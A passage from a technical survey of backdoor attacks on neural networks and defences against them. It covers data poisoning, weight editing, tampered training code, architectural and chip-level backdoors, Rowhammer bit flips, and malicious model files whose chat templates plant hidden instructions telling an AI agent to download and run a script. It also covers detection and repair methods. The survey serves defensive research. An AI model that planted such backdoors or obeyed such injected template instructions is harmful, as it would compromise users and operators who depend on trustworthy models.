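An attacker who can write any weights doesn't necessarily do better by choosing them by hand. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) compared poisoning with the hand-editing method of Hong, Carlini and Kurakin on CIFAR-10. The attacker only wanted the network to make mistakes when the trigger was present, so low accuracy on triggered pictures meant success. The comparison used the best of 50 networks made with each method.

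| Network | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy on triggered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 81.4% | 77.8% |
| Poisoned | 81.2% | 10.1% |
| Edited by hand | 77.0% | 19.6% |

The poisoned network's weights were better for the attacker in both respects. But an attacker with write access could have installed those same weights, so these results don't contradict the argument.

### When the defender can retrain or inspect the data

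The argument fails if the defender can retrain the network from scratch, because poisoning is then the greater danger. Retraining starts from new random weights, which removes any edit to the old ones. But if the training set is poisoned, the new network learns the backdoor again. The new backdoor may by chance be stronger or weaker than the old one, as happened in Hu and colleagues' repeated runs.

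Bober-Irizar and colleagues tested part of this. They took CIFAR-10 networks with backdoors, replaced the weights with random values and retrained the networks to recognise celebrities. Afterwards the trigger had no more effect on the poisoned or edited networks than on a clean one. This confirms that a backdoor stored only in the weights disappears when the weights are replaced. But the celebrity photographs were clean, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the defender reuses poisoned data.

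They also fine-tuned networks trained on German traffic signs to recognise Belgian ones. The edited backdoor disappeared after one pass through the new data, while the poisoned one faded slowly. Edited backdoors had mostly survived fine-tuning in tests by Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, so the change of task may explain why this one did not.

Inspecting the training data can't reveal a backdoor that an attacker added by editing the weights, because the edit leaves no trace in the data. A defender who finds the data clean and concludes that the network is safe will miss the backdoor.

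A full-knowledge attacker who can choose between the two methods will poison the data if the defender retrains the network, and edit the network if the defender only checks the data. A defender could stop both by checking the data carefully and then retraining from scratch, but the protection against poisoning would be only as good as the check. A claim to have beaten "the full-knowledge attacker" is therefore incomplete unless it states what the attacker could change and what the defender could examine or redo.

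### Write access matters more than knowledge

Most of this attacker's strength seems to come from write access to the weights. Cao and colleagues' DFBA attack needs no data, Qi and colleagues' attack doesn't read the existing weights, and GPT-6 Astra planted backdoors without using data or running the networks.

Knowledge helps an attacker less if they can't also change the model's weights. The CleanSheet attacker, who changes nothing, can't choose the trigger freely. In Liao and colleagues' experiments, full knowledge made a clear difference to poisoners only when they used little poisoned data.

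A defender can make the threat model more realistic by relaxing its assumptions about the attacker. An attacker who doesn't know the inference set can still plant the backdoor, but ordinary inputs are more likely to set it off. Removing the assumption of write access rules out every weight-editing attack.

### Knowing the defence

The definition of a full-knowledge attacker does not require them to know which defence they face. An attacker could have every training example and every weight and still not know that the defender will run a particular detector. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence, may therefore succeed where an attacker who knows more about the data and model but not the defence fails.

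Koh and colleagues designed poisoning attacks specifically to evade data filters, and these attacks got past filters that stopped every existing attack they tried. A defender who had tested only against the older attacks would have thought the filters reliable.

Papers on backdoor defence differ in how they treat an attacker who knows about the defence. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* covers this attacker as a separate scenario in an appendix. Yang and colleagues assume "strong adversaries" with complete knowledge of the model and full control of its training, but their description of the attacker doesn't mention the detector. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a defender should assume that the attacker knows the defence, apart from any random choices made in secret.

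### Attackers who change something else

The full-knowledge attacker can change the data and the weights, but even a perfect defence against those changes may not stop attackers who change the training code, the architecture or the chip.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, studied an attacker who tampers with the code that calculates the loss, for instance in a widely used open-source library. They call the attack blind because the attacker never sees the training data, the training run or the finished network. During training, the altered code makes triggered copies of some of the victim's own pictures, gives them the target label, and calculates a backdoor loss $\ell_{m^*}$ alongside the normal loss $\ell_m$. The training algorithm then minimises

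$$\ell_{\text{blind}}=\alpha_0\ell_m+\alpha_1\ell_{m^*}+\alpha_2\ell_{ev}$$

The right balance between the terms depends on data that the attacker can't see, so the code calculates the coefficients $\alpha$ while the network trains. The optional term $\ell_{ev}$ penalises whatever a known defence detects. This attacker can therefore be adaptive without knowing the data or the network, which is another reason to treat knowledge of the defence as a separate assumption.

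On ImageNet, a network trained with the altered code classified 65.3% of ordinary pictures correctly, the same as one trained with unaltered code, and its backdoor worked 99% of the time. In another experiment, the attack added a hidden task to a network that counts the faces in a photograph. When the trigger was present, the network identified four particular people with 62% accuracy.

When an attacker alters the training code, the finished network is still an ordinary set of weights. An attacker who edits weights could have produced the same network, so the difference doesn't matter to a defender who examines only the network. A defender who retrains is worse off against altered code, because it will plant the backdoor again even with clean data and new random weights.

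Bober-Irizar and colleagues put the backdoor in the architecture. They connected one layer directly to the input picture and gave it a fixed calculation that outputs very large numbers if the picture contains a small checkerboard and almost nothing otherwise. The calculation has no trainable weights, so training can't switch it off directly. After complete retraining on celebrity photographs, accuracy on triggered pictures was no better than random guessing, about an eighth of the accuracy on ordinary pictures.

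In exchange for this persistence, the attacker gave up control over the target class, because they didn't know what weights the victim would end up with and the checkerboard affected all the classes in the same way. Anyone who examines the architecture can also see the direct connection from the input, and Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggest rejecting architectures that have one.

Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, regained some of this control in models that handle both pictures and text. Their altered architecture changes the model's internal state $\phi(x)$ at one layer to

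$$\tilde\phi(x)=\phi(x)+s\,T(x)$$

where $T(x)$ is 1 if the text contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The vector $s$ pushes the model towards a behaviour of the attacker's choice, such as favouring a brand. The attacker calculates $s$ from the model's internal states before releasing it, so retraining from scratch would probably spoil the effect even though the altered architecture remained.

An architectural backdoor can also do things that an edit to the weights normally can't. Servers often process requests from several users in one batch, and an ordinary architecture keeps these requests separate whatever its weights. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler and Petrov, 2025) shows that an attacker who alters the architecture can read and control other users' inputs and outputs in the same batch. The paper also presents a defence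 that analyses the architecture to prove that one user's request can't affect another's. Progress against other architectural backdoors is harder to measure because, according to the survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), no mainstream benchmark yet contains detailed labels showing which parts of a network are malicious.

*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) splits the backdoor between the network and the chip that runs it. In its scenario, a company sends its network to an outside manufacturer for use on a custom chip. The attacker edits up to three neurons so that they respond unusually strongly to the trigger, but doesn't connect them to the target class. A small circuit on the chip detects this response and raises the target class's score.

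When the researchers ran the edited network without the malicious chip, at most 0.6% of triggered pictures went to the target class. With it, 93% to 100% did, depending on the network and the version of the attack. Preparing the three-neuron version requires some ordinary pictures. The researchers normally used 100, but five were enough for a 70% success rate in one test.

A defender who inspects only the network will find little sign of a HAMLOCK backdoor. Two detectors recognised 81% to 100% of the triggered inputs in networks edited with DFBA, but did no better than guessing on HAMLOCK's networks. Amgain and colleagues didn't test methods for inspecting the chip, but argue that such methods would fail because HAMLOCK's circuit adds at most 0.1% to the chip's area. This argument is plausible, but it is weaker evidence than a test.

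| What the attacker changes | If the defender retrains from scratch on the same data | Where the defender could find evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The backdoor forms again | Training set, network |
| Weights | The backdoor disappears | Network |
| Training code | The backdoor forms again if the defender reuses the code | Code, network |
| Architecture | The backdoor can survive | Architecture |
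| Weights and chip | The edit disappears, but the manufacturer can repeat it on the new weights | Edited neurons, chip |

The full-knowledge attacker is the strongest only among attackers who tamper with the data and the weights. Someone who knows much less but controls the training code can plant a backdoor even if the defender checks every training example and discards all the old weights.

### What worst-case planning costs

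A defender who accepts only defences that stop the full-knowledge attacker may discard some that would stop most real attackers. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from ordinary poisoning. The attacker knows the data, the learning algorithm and the weights, but can only add training examples. The defence limits how much any one example can change the network during training and adds random noise to the changes.

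The defence halved the loss of accuracy from randomly mislabelled examples. It also stopped an attack that used a single poisoned example to make the network misclassify a chosen picture, and forced attackers who used several examples to add more. It did little against another attack, which the researchers call "strong, yet unrealistic". Someone who required a defence to stop every attack would reject this one and lose its protection against the others. These attacks don't plant backdoors, so the experiment doesn't show how well the defence would work against backdoors, but someone defending against them can face the same choice.

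The 2022 paper *Contributor-Aware Defenses Against Adversarial Backdoor Attacks* takes the criticism further, calling worst-case backdoor settings "ill-posed" because they depend on unrealistic attackers. This objection matters most when a defender wants to estimate how much harm to expect, since the worst case may be very unlikely. It matters less when the defender wants a guarantee, because a defence that provably stops the worst-case attacker also stops realistic ones.

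Impossibility results have the opposite limitation, because a result proved for a strong attacker may not hold for a weaker one. Suppose someone proves that, for every detector, an attacker who can set all the weights can build a backdoor that the detector will miss. An attacker who can only add 250 documents to a language model's training data can't set the weights directly, and training may never produce the weights the proof relies on. To extend the result to this attacker, someone would have to show that poisoned documents can produce an equally well-hidden backdoor.

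## How an attacker could gain this access, and what closes each route

Four kinds of attacker could come close to having both full knowledge of the data and the ability to change the weights: a company hired to train the network, someone who publishes a model for others to download, an insider or intruder who can overwrite stored weights, and someone who runs a program on the same computer as the network.

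| Attacker | Knows the training set? | Knows the network? | Knows the inference set? | What they can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired trainer | Yes | Yes | No | Data, training code, random choices and weights, until delivery |
| Publisher | Only their own, not the data a user adds later | Yes | No | The whole model file, until the user downloads it |
| Insider or intruder | Often | Yes | Sometimes | Stored weights, perhaps also the training set |
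| Program on the same computer | Usually not | Yes, if the model is public | No, but similar inputs are easy to find | Some bits of the weights, while the network is in memory |

An insider at a bank that scans cheques all day and classifies them overnight could know everything the full-knowledge attacker knows. The other three would normally have to guess what inputs the network will receive.

### A hired trainer

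A company that trains a network on a customer's data knows the training set, the architecture and every weight. It doesn't know the inference set, but it can set aside some of the training data as a sample of ordinary inputs.

Inspecting the delivered weights may not protect the customer, because a malicious trainer could use a construction like the one in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026). A better control would be a proof that the company trained the network as agreed. *ZKBoost* (2026) defines such a proof for models built from decision trees, and the same idea applies to neural networks. The company first commits to the dataset and the finished model, which keeps both hidden from everyone else and prevents the company from changing them later. It then proves that running the agreed training algorithm on the committed data produces the committed model.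 The company can't produce a valid proof unless it has such a dataset and model.

For a neural network, the proof also has to cover the random numbers. If $D$ is the data and $r$ stands for the random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, the company has to prove that

$$\Theta=\text{Train}(D,r)$$

A company that can choose $r$ can satisfy this equation and still cheat. It could train the network many times with different values of $r$ and deliver the result that suits it best. It could also choose numbers that only look random, and researchers have constructed a backdoor that tampers only with these numbers. The customer therefore has to supply $r$, or contribute to it after the company has committed to its own share.

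Even a valid proof doesn't rule out a backdoor. If the customer's data already contains poisoned examples, training the model as agreed will plant the backdoor, and the proof will still be valid. The same is true if the agreed training code contains an attack like Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's, because the company proves only that it ran that code.

These proofs are also hard to produce. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), proving training is much harder than proving inference, because training runs for a long time, each step depends on earlier results, and the process often uses random numbers. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) attempts to prove training for large language models while hiding the weights and training data from the auditor. Many models store their weights in a compact, "quantized" form that allows only a small set of values, so an auditor who guessed the contents of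 a row of weights could confirm the guess by recomputing the row's commitment. To prevent this, the method mixes a random number into each commitment.

### The publisher of a model

Hiding the data and weights could help a publisher prove how they trained a model without releasing the data, but it doesn't help a customer who supplied the data and receives the weights.

A publisher knows all the weights and can change anything in the file before users download it. The publisher doesn't know which data users will fine-tune the model on, but in Kurita and colleagues' experiments, similar data was often enough for the attack to work.

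Attackers already publish malicious models, although the known ones don't rely on the weights. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan, on 26 November 2026, of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish a model. The scan found five malicious models, uploaded by two attackers and downloaded 2,428 times. Both attackers misused the chat template, a small program inside the model file that turns a conversation into the text the model reads. When a trigger phrase appeared, one attacker's template added a hidden instruction for an AI agent to download and run a script. The other attacker hid a Windows program at the end of the file, in a part that the software loading the model never reads, and later changed the template so that the model asked users to run a command that starts the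 program.

A template that reacts to a trigger phrase behaves much like a backdoor but leaves the weights unchanged, so Düzgün's tool can remove the template and keep the weights. The tool searches for malicious templates and hidden data without running the model, so it would probably miss a backdoor in the weights.

As of early December 2026, no one is publicly known to have used a backdoor in a model's weights against a real victim. PoisonGPT was a demonstration, although *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, an article from the security company AISLE, presents it as an example of this happening "in the wild". In the attack reported in TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'*, researchers altered a handful of dormant neurons in a language model, also as a demonstration. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that there are none,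 because victims of a backdoor that works well have no reason to look for it.

The usual controls on downloaded files are cryptographic hashes and signatures. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, the file's hash. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same hash. To sign a file, the publisher combines its hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

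A valid signature shows that the file hasn't changed since the publisher signed it, which protects users from impostors and from tampering in transit. It doesn't show that the publisher was honest, because a dishonest publisher can sign a backdoored model too. For example, the attacker who changed the template later could have signed both versions. A user who accepted only the earlier version's hash would have rejected the new template, but the hidden program would already have been on their disk.

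A proof of training would give users more protection. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes a scheme in which the publisher commits to the dataset and the weights and proves that training on the dataset produced the weights. Auditors can later request the results of other calculations on the committed data and weights. A publisher couldn't produce the proof for weights edited after training, but could for weights trained on poisoned data. An auditor who can't see the examples would have to think of a calculation that reveals the poisoning.

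### An insider or intruder who alters stored weights

An employee may have access to the training set, the weights and records of past inputs. An intruder may have access only to the weights, but that is enough for Cao and colleagues' DFBA attack, which takes less than a second. Either of them can leave a backdoor in the stored model that still works after they lose access.

Hashes work well against this attacker because the defender once had the right weights and can record their hash when training ends. Checking the weights against that hash before each use would detect GPT-6 Astra's change to six parameters as reliably as a complete replacement of the network. The defender doesn't need to know anything about the trigger or how the attack works.

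The recorded hash has to be somewhere the attacker can't reach, because an intruder who can overwrite both the weights and the hash can make the altered weights pass the check. A signature avoids this problem if the private key is on a separate machine. An insider who holds the key, or who edits the weights before anyone signs them, can still add a backdoor that passes the check. So can an insider who poisons the training set, unless the company also has a trusted hash of the clean data.

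Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) calls for protecting the integrity of language models from development to deployment. Checking the stored weights file is only part of this, because the computer runs a copy of the weights in memory, which an attacker may be able to change.

### A program that corrupts weights in memory

Rowhammer lets a program change memory that it has no permission to write to. A memory chip stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the chip refreshes its rows of capacitors, typically every 64 milliseconds. Repeatedly accessing one row makes the neighbouring rows leak faster. If a capacitor loses too much charge before the next refresh, its bit flips.

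Only some bits flip in this way, and which ones flip varies from chip to chip because of small manufacturing differences. An attacker has to find bits that will flip and whose flipping changes the network in a useful way. Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021) were the first to plant a backdoor like this on real hardware, in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*.

On some models, one flipped bit can be enough. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, presented an attack called OneFlip on networks that store each weight as a 32-bit number:

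$$v=(-1)^{\text{sign}}\times 2^{\text{exponent}-127}\times(1+\text{mantissa})$$

A weight of 0.75 has a sign of 0, an exponent of 126 and a mantissa of 0.5. Flipping the last bit of the exponent changes 126 to 127, which doubles the weight to 1.5. If the weight connects a normally quiet neuron to the target class, doubling it hardly affects ordinary pictures but has a large effect when a trigger makes the neuron respond strongly.

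Across four image datasets, OneFlip had an average attack success rate of 99.6% and lowered clean accuracy by an average of 0.06 percentage points. The attack works only with both the bit flip and the trigger. On CIFAR-10, the model classified 14% of pictures as the target class with the trigger alone and 10% with the flip alone, which is about the share that belongs to that class.

An attacker using OneFlip needs the network's architecture and weights, a small set of ordinary pictures, and a program running on the same machine as the network, but not the training data. Li, Meng and colleagues point out that many companies keep their models secret and that getting a program onto the right machine may be difficult. They conclude that "the practical risk remains low".

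Other attacks avoid some of these limits. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* presents a one-bit attack on quantized models, which OneFlip doesn't cover. Wang, Tang and colleagues planted backdoors by flipping bits with only partial knowledge of the network (*Tossing in the Dark*).

However, OneFlip did worse in tests on real memory chips. Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ROBBIN*, repeated the attack on three ordinary chips and found that hammering also flipped other bits nearby. An unintended flip can do serious damage, since flipping a different exponent bit turns 0.75 into about $2.5\times10^{38}$. On the larger of their two networks, OneFlip's attack success rate was 70% to 86%, and clean accuracy fell from 93% to between 53% and 75%.

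ROBBIN, their own attack, published in August 2026, accounts for every bit flip that a particular chip produces. Its attack success rate was about 90% on all three chips, with clean accuracy above 83%. The attacker needs the model's weights, a program running with ordinary user privileges on the same machine, a record of which bits flip in that machine's memory, and some control over where the computer places the weights in memory.

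Part of ROBBIN's success comes from its trigger, not from the changed weights. The trigger is a patch that covers about a tenth of the picture, with a pattern tuned to the network. On the smaller network, the patch sent 49% to 62% of pictures to the target class even with the weights intact. It therefore works partly as an adversarial example, and the flipped bits account for only the remaining 30 to 40 percentage points.

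In *BridgeHammer*, Wang, Roy and Fei (November 2026) extended the attack to computers whose main processor and graphics processor share memory. The network runs on the graphics processor, and the attacker's program runs on the main one. The researchers tested three networks on CIFAR-10, each in a quantized and a full-precision version. Across these six configurations, the average attack success rate was 88.9%, and the average clean accuracy was 86.3%, compared with about 92% before the attack. Accuracy fell by between half a point and 11 points. Testing the network before deployment wouldn't reveal this loss, because the attacker corrupts the weights afterwards.

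BridgeHammer's attacker must know the model and the software that runs it, have a record of the memory's weak spots, and be able to follow the victim's program and briefly pause it. The ability to pause it is a strong assumption, because operating systems normally let users pause only their own programs. Wang, Roy and Fei tested the attack on one type of computer.

An attacker who only wants to break a network needs to know much less. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that requires the architecture but neither the weights nor any data. Quantized networks still store a few numbers at high precision, and random bit flips in those numbers are very destructive. In one image classifier, a single flip in one of them typically lowered accuracy by 75 percentage points, while a flip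 in an ordinary weight typically didn't lower it at all. On a real computer, the attack reduced ten models, including four language models, to within about two points of random guessing. Keeping weights secret therefore doesn't prevent sabotage. A backdoor attacker has a harder task, because the network must keep working on ordinary inputs.

### Protecting the weights in memory

The flipped bits exist only in memory, so reloading the model from disk removes both the backdoor and the evidence of it. Roy and colleagues point out that an inspector who loads a fresh copy of the model will be examining clean weights.

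The defender therefore has to check the copy in use. Wang, Roy and Fei calculated a SHA-256 hash of the weights in memory just before the network answered its first query, and stopped the program if the hash was wrong. This detected the corruption and took 206 milliseconds for their largest quantized network, which is 24 megabytes. At the same speed, hashing a 16-gigabyte language model would take about two minutes, which may be acceptable once but not before every query. If the defender checks only occasionally, an attacker can flip a bit between checks, as Li, Meng and colleagues note.

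Preventing the flips would be better than detecting them, but the protections built into memory chips are incomplete. Abumandour and colleagues review several of these protections. Many chips refresh the neighbours of rows that are accessed unusually often, but attackers have found access patterns that evade this. Error-correcting memory can repair some flipped bits, but researchers have still produced Rowhammer flips in it. Under a newer standard, memory counts the accesses to each row, which requires new hardware.

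Software can also keep different programs' data physically apart in memory. Abumandour and colleagues expect two systems that do this, Citadel and ZebRAM, to stop any Rowhammer attack by one program on another. Citadel uses 7.2% more memory on average, and ZebRAM uses up to 50% more.

Roy and colleagues instead tried keeping the weights out of the parts of memory where bits flip. Clean accuracy on the smaller network returned to 91%, and ROBBIN's success rate fell to what the trigger achieves alone. The vulnerable parts made up 7%, 37% and 61% of the memory on their three chips, so avoiding all of them could leave less than half of a chip's memory for storing weights. ROBBIN needs only a small number of these places, so avoiding just the worst of them might be enough, but nobody has yet tested this against an attacker who adapts.

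A simpler control is to run the network on a computer that no outsider can use, since all these attacks need a program on the same machine. That wouldn't stop a malicious chip manufacturer like the one in HAMLOCK.

### Whether these attackers are realistic

*Contributor-Aware Defenses Against Adversarial Backdoor Attacks* calls worst-case backdoor settings "ill-posed", arguing that an attacker could gain privileged access to training only through "a catastrophic failure of operational security". It also argues that companies rarely outsource training, and that a training company caught planting backdoors would ruin its reputation.

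As an alternative, the paper considers an attacker who can only contribute some of the training data. The defender trains a separate classifier on each contributor's labels and combines the classifiers' answers, so one dishonest contributor can corrupt only one classifier. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy on triggered pictures from 12% to 93%. An effective defence can therefore be possible when the attacker is less powerful, but this one does not stop someone who edits the finished weights.

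The objection is strongest when the attacker is an insider or an intruder. Someone who can overwrite a company's weights may also be able to replace the software around the network, which could be easier and do more harm. But companies suffer serious security failures, and checking a hash is an easy precaution against one of the consequences.

Reputation gives a training company's managers a good reason to be honest, but only if customers are likely to discover a backdoor. It is less likely to deter a dishonest employee or someone who has broken into the company's systems.

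The objection doesn't apply to published models, because users choose to download them and the attacker doesn't have to get past anyone's security. A publisher with a new account also has no reputation to lose. The five models that Düzgün found show that some attackers are willing to try this, although those attackers put their instructions in the template, not the weights.

For attacks on memory, the evidence mostly supports the objection. OneFlip's own designers consider the practical risk low, and BridgeHammer adds further requirements.

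*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. Grosse and colleagues found that the assumptions behind all six kinds of attack they studied, including backdoors, hold for some real systems, but that research is "often too generous with the attacker". For example, papers on backdoors often assume that the attacker can alter more of the training data than companies would let an outsider access. Outsiders who had any access to a model could usually only submit queries and see the answers. The survey is less informative about insiders and malicious publishers, and Grosse and colleagues caution that real systems may be more exposed than their questions about public access could show.

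The risk of weight editing therefore depends mainly on where the model came from. A company that trains its own network, runs it on its own computers and checks the hashes has more reason to worry about poisoned data than about edited weights. Someone who downloads a model from a stranger has to assume that the publisher could have chosen any weights. A signature doesn't show whether those weights contain a backdoor, so the user has to examine the model itself unless the publisher can prove how they trained it.

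## How well inspection and repair of the model work

Someone who receives a finished network can inspect it for a backdoor, or try to repair it without knowing whether it has one. Researchers have tested both methods mostly on backdoors planted through training, so the results are weaker evidence about backdoors planted by editing weights.

### Reconstructing the trigger

A trigger has to send any input to the target class, and most triggers are small. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, turned this into a test. In an honest digit classifier, making every other digit look like a 7 takes a large change to each picture, but in a backdoored one a nine-pixel patch is enough. Let $\delta_i$ be the size of the smallest single change that sends all inputs to class $i$, and $|T|$ the size of the trigger. If $t$ is the target class, then

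$$\delta_t\le|T|\ll\min_{i\ne t}\delta_i$$

The first inequality holds for any trigger that works on every input, because the smallest change that works can't be larger than the trigger. The second relies on the assumption that the attacker chose a small trigger and left most classes without a backdoor.

The defender doesn't know the trigger or the target class, so they search for a trigger for every class in turn. For class $y$, they look for the mask $m$ and pattern $\Delta$ that minimise

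$$\sum_{x\in X}\mathcal{L}\left(F_\Theta\left((1-m)x+m\Delta\right),y\right)+\lambda|m|$$

where $X$ is a set of clean pictures. The sum is low when the network assigns the patched pictures to class $y$. The second term, $|m|$, adds up the values of the mask and so measures roughly how many pixels the patch covers, and $\lambda$ determines how strongly the search favours small patches. The search follows gradients, so the defender needs white-box access. They also need some correctly labelled pictures, but not the original training set.

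Suppose the searches on the digit classifier give these made-up patch sizes:

| Class | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels in the smallest patch | 62 | 48 | 57 | 55 | 60 | 52 | 58 | 9 | 50 | 64 |

The median patch size is 56 pixels, and the median distance from it is 5. The patch for class 7 is 47 pixels smaller than the median, more than nine times the median distance, while no other patch differs from the median by more than 8 pixels. The defender concludes that the network has a backdoor with 7 as its target class. They also have an approximate copy of the trigger, which they can use to train the network to ignore the trigger or to find and remove the neurons that respond to it.

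An attacker can avoid detection by breaking either assumption, using a faint pattern spread over the whole picture instead of a small one, or a trigger that sends only some classes of input to the target. Wang and colleagues recognised the second problem and proposed a modified search for triggers of that kind. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) points out that methods of this kind also miss triggers that aren't fixed patterns, such as a change in a picture's style. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin tested attackers who edited the weights and knew about Neural Cleanse, and these attackers evaded it on most of the MNIST networks.

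The search can also raise false alarms, because an honest network may have a natural weakness of the kind that CleanSheet exploits.

### Training a classifier to judge models

A defender can train a classifier to recognise backdoored models without deciding in advance what a backdoor looks like. They train many clean and backdoored networks, give each one the same test inputs, and record the outputs. The classifier learns to distinguish the two groups from those outputs, while the same training process adjusts the test inputs to make the difference clearer. *Universal Litmus Patterns* (Kolouri, Saha and colleagues, 2020) introduced test inputs of this kind. To check a suspect model, the defender only has to submit the test inputs to it and run the classifier on the outputs, so they don't need to see the model's weights.

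Networks with different architectures give different outputs even when none has a backdoor, which is the weakness of this approach. ARCGEN, a detector by Yang and colleagues, passes the outputs through extra layers before checking them for signs of a backdoor. During training, a second classifier learns to identify each model's architecture from what these layers produce, and the layers learn to prevent this.

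Yang and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The table shows AUCs for networks that classify German traffic signs, with backdoors planted by the poisoning method of Gu and colleagues. MNTD is another earlier detector. The detectors had trained on networks with the first two architectures but not the others.

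| Detector | Small network | ResNet-18 | MobileNet-V2 (new) | EfficientNet-B0 (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Litmus Patterns | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| MNTD | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| ARCGEN | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.62 |

ARCGEN was much better on new architectures, but its score of 0.62 on EfficientNet is not far above guessing. Its EfficientNet scores were higher with other datasets, at 0.79 on MNIST and 0.75 on CIFAR-10. It also recognised a kind of poisoning it had not seen in training, with AUCs of about 0.9 on new architectures.

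For each dataset of small pictures, the defender trained 1,536 networks, which took 48 hours on eight GPUs. The defender also needed data similar to the victim's. When Yang and colleagues trained the detector on ten ImageNet classes and tested it on models for ten different classes, the overall AUC was about 0.75. A defender also has to train a new detector for a task with a different number of classes.

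Yang and colleagues assume an attacker who controls training, but their tests used poisoning attacks, some with special training procedures, and none edited weights by hand. They also tested attackers who knew the detector completely, including its test inputs. One tried to make the signs of a backdoor depend on the architecture, but failed to plant a working backdoor. Another fine-tuned backdoored models to lower their suspicion scores, which reduced the detector's overall AUC to 0.686. Yang and colleagues count this as robust, partly because MNTD did worse. However, at that AUC the detector would rank a clean model as more suspicious than a backdoored one in almost a third of comparisons.

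### Fine-tuning and pruning

A defender may prefer to repair a model without first deciding whether it has a backdoor. Fine-tuning on clean examples may make the network forget the trigger, but it doesn't change a neuron that never responds to those examples, because the gradient for its weights is zero. Cao and colleagues relied on this in their data-free attack.

Pruning uses the same inactivity against the attacker by removing the neurons that respond least to clean pictures. An attacker can avoid this by using neurons that the network also needs, so that removing them damages it. Fine-pruning prunes the network and then fine-tunes it to recover the lost accuracy. Even so, Wang and colleagues found that fine-pruning quickly reduced the accuracy of one of their traffic sign models.

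Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*, compared several repairs on the same poisoned networks, giving each defender 5% of the clean training data. The table shows attack success rates for fine-pruning, Neural Cleanse and their own method. The attackers poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10 or 0.5% of ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and did not adapt to the defences.

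| Dataset and trigger | No defence | Fine-pruning | Neural Cleanse | Weight symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small patch | 88.7% | 1.2% | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| CIFAR-10, pattern blended into the whole picture | 99.6% | 49.5% | 99.6% | 10.5% |
| CIFAR-10, clean-label poisoning | 98.3% | 73.0% | 0.6% | 2.4% |
| ImageNet100, small patch | 99.8% | 9.8% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| ImageNet100, pattern blended into the whole picture | 94.3% | 63.3% | 94.3% | 12.6% |

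All three methods removed most of the effect of a small patch. Neural Cleanse had no effect on the backdoor triggered by the blended pattern, presumably because it searches for an unusually small trigger and so found nothing to repair. Fine-pruning weakened that backdoor but left it working about half the time or more. Tests with patches alone would have made the three methods look about equally good.

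### Repair through weight symmetry

Peng and colleagues' own method relies on the fact that the order of neurons within a layer doesn't affect the network's output. Suppose a hidden layer has two neurons, one that responds to the loop in a 9 and one that responds to the trigger. If the defender swaps them, together with their incoming and outgoing connections, the network's outputs stay exactly the same, but its list of weights changes. Averaging the original and swapped weights gives two identical neurons that each respond partly to the loop and partly to the trigger, so neither responds properly to its original feature.

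The defender makes a reordered copy of the suspect network, choosing the order so that matching neurons behave as differently as possible. They then connect the two sets of weights, $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, by a curve:

$$\gamma(t)=(1-t)^2\theta_A+2t(1-t)\theta_{AB}+t^2\theta_B$$

At $t=0$ the curve gives the original network, and at $t=1$ it gives the reordered copy. The defender trains the middle weights $\theta_{AB}$ on clean data so that networks along the curve perform the ordinary task well. Nothing in this training preserves the backdoor, so it tends to be weak towards the middle of the curve. The defender picks the network at $t=0.4$, reorders its neurons to match the original, and trains a second curve between the two to regain accuracy. Peng and colleagues repeat the procedure three times for image classifiers.

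They also prove that, under certain conditions, reordering raises an upper bound on the average loss along the curve. A higher bound on the loss for triggered inputs allows the backdoor to fail but doesn't guarantee that it will, so the evidence that the method removes backdoors is experimental.

The experiments covered eleven attacks on classifiers, some of which only poisoned data while others also controlled training. The repair reduced the attack success rate below 15% every time, which Peng and colleagues count as a successful repair. But a backdoor that works on one picture in eight is still useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly. In the main comparison, the repair lowered clean accuracy by up to 5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and up to 9 on ImageNet100.

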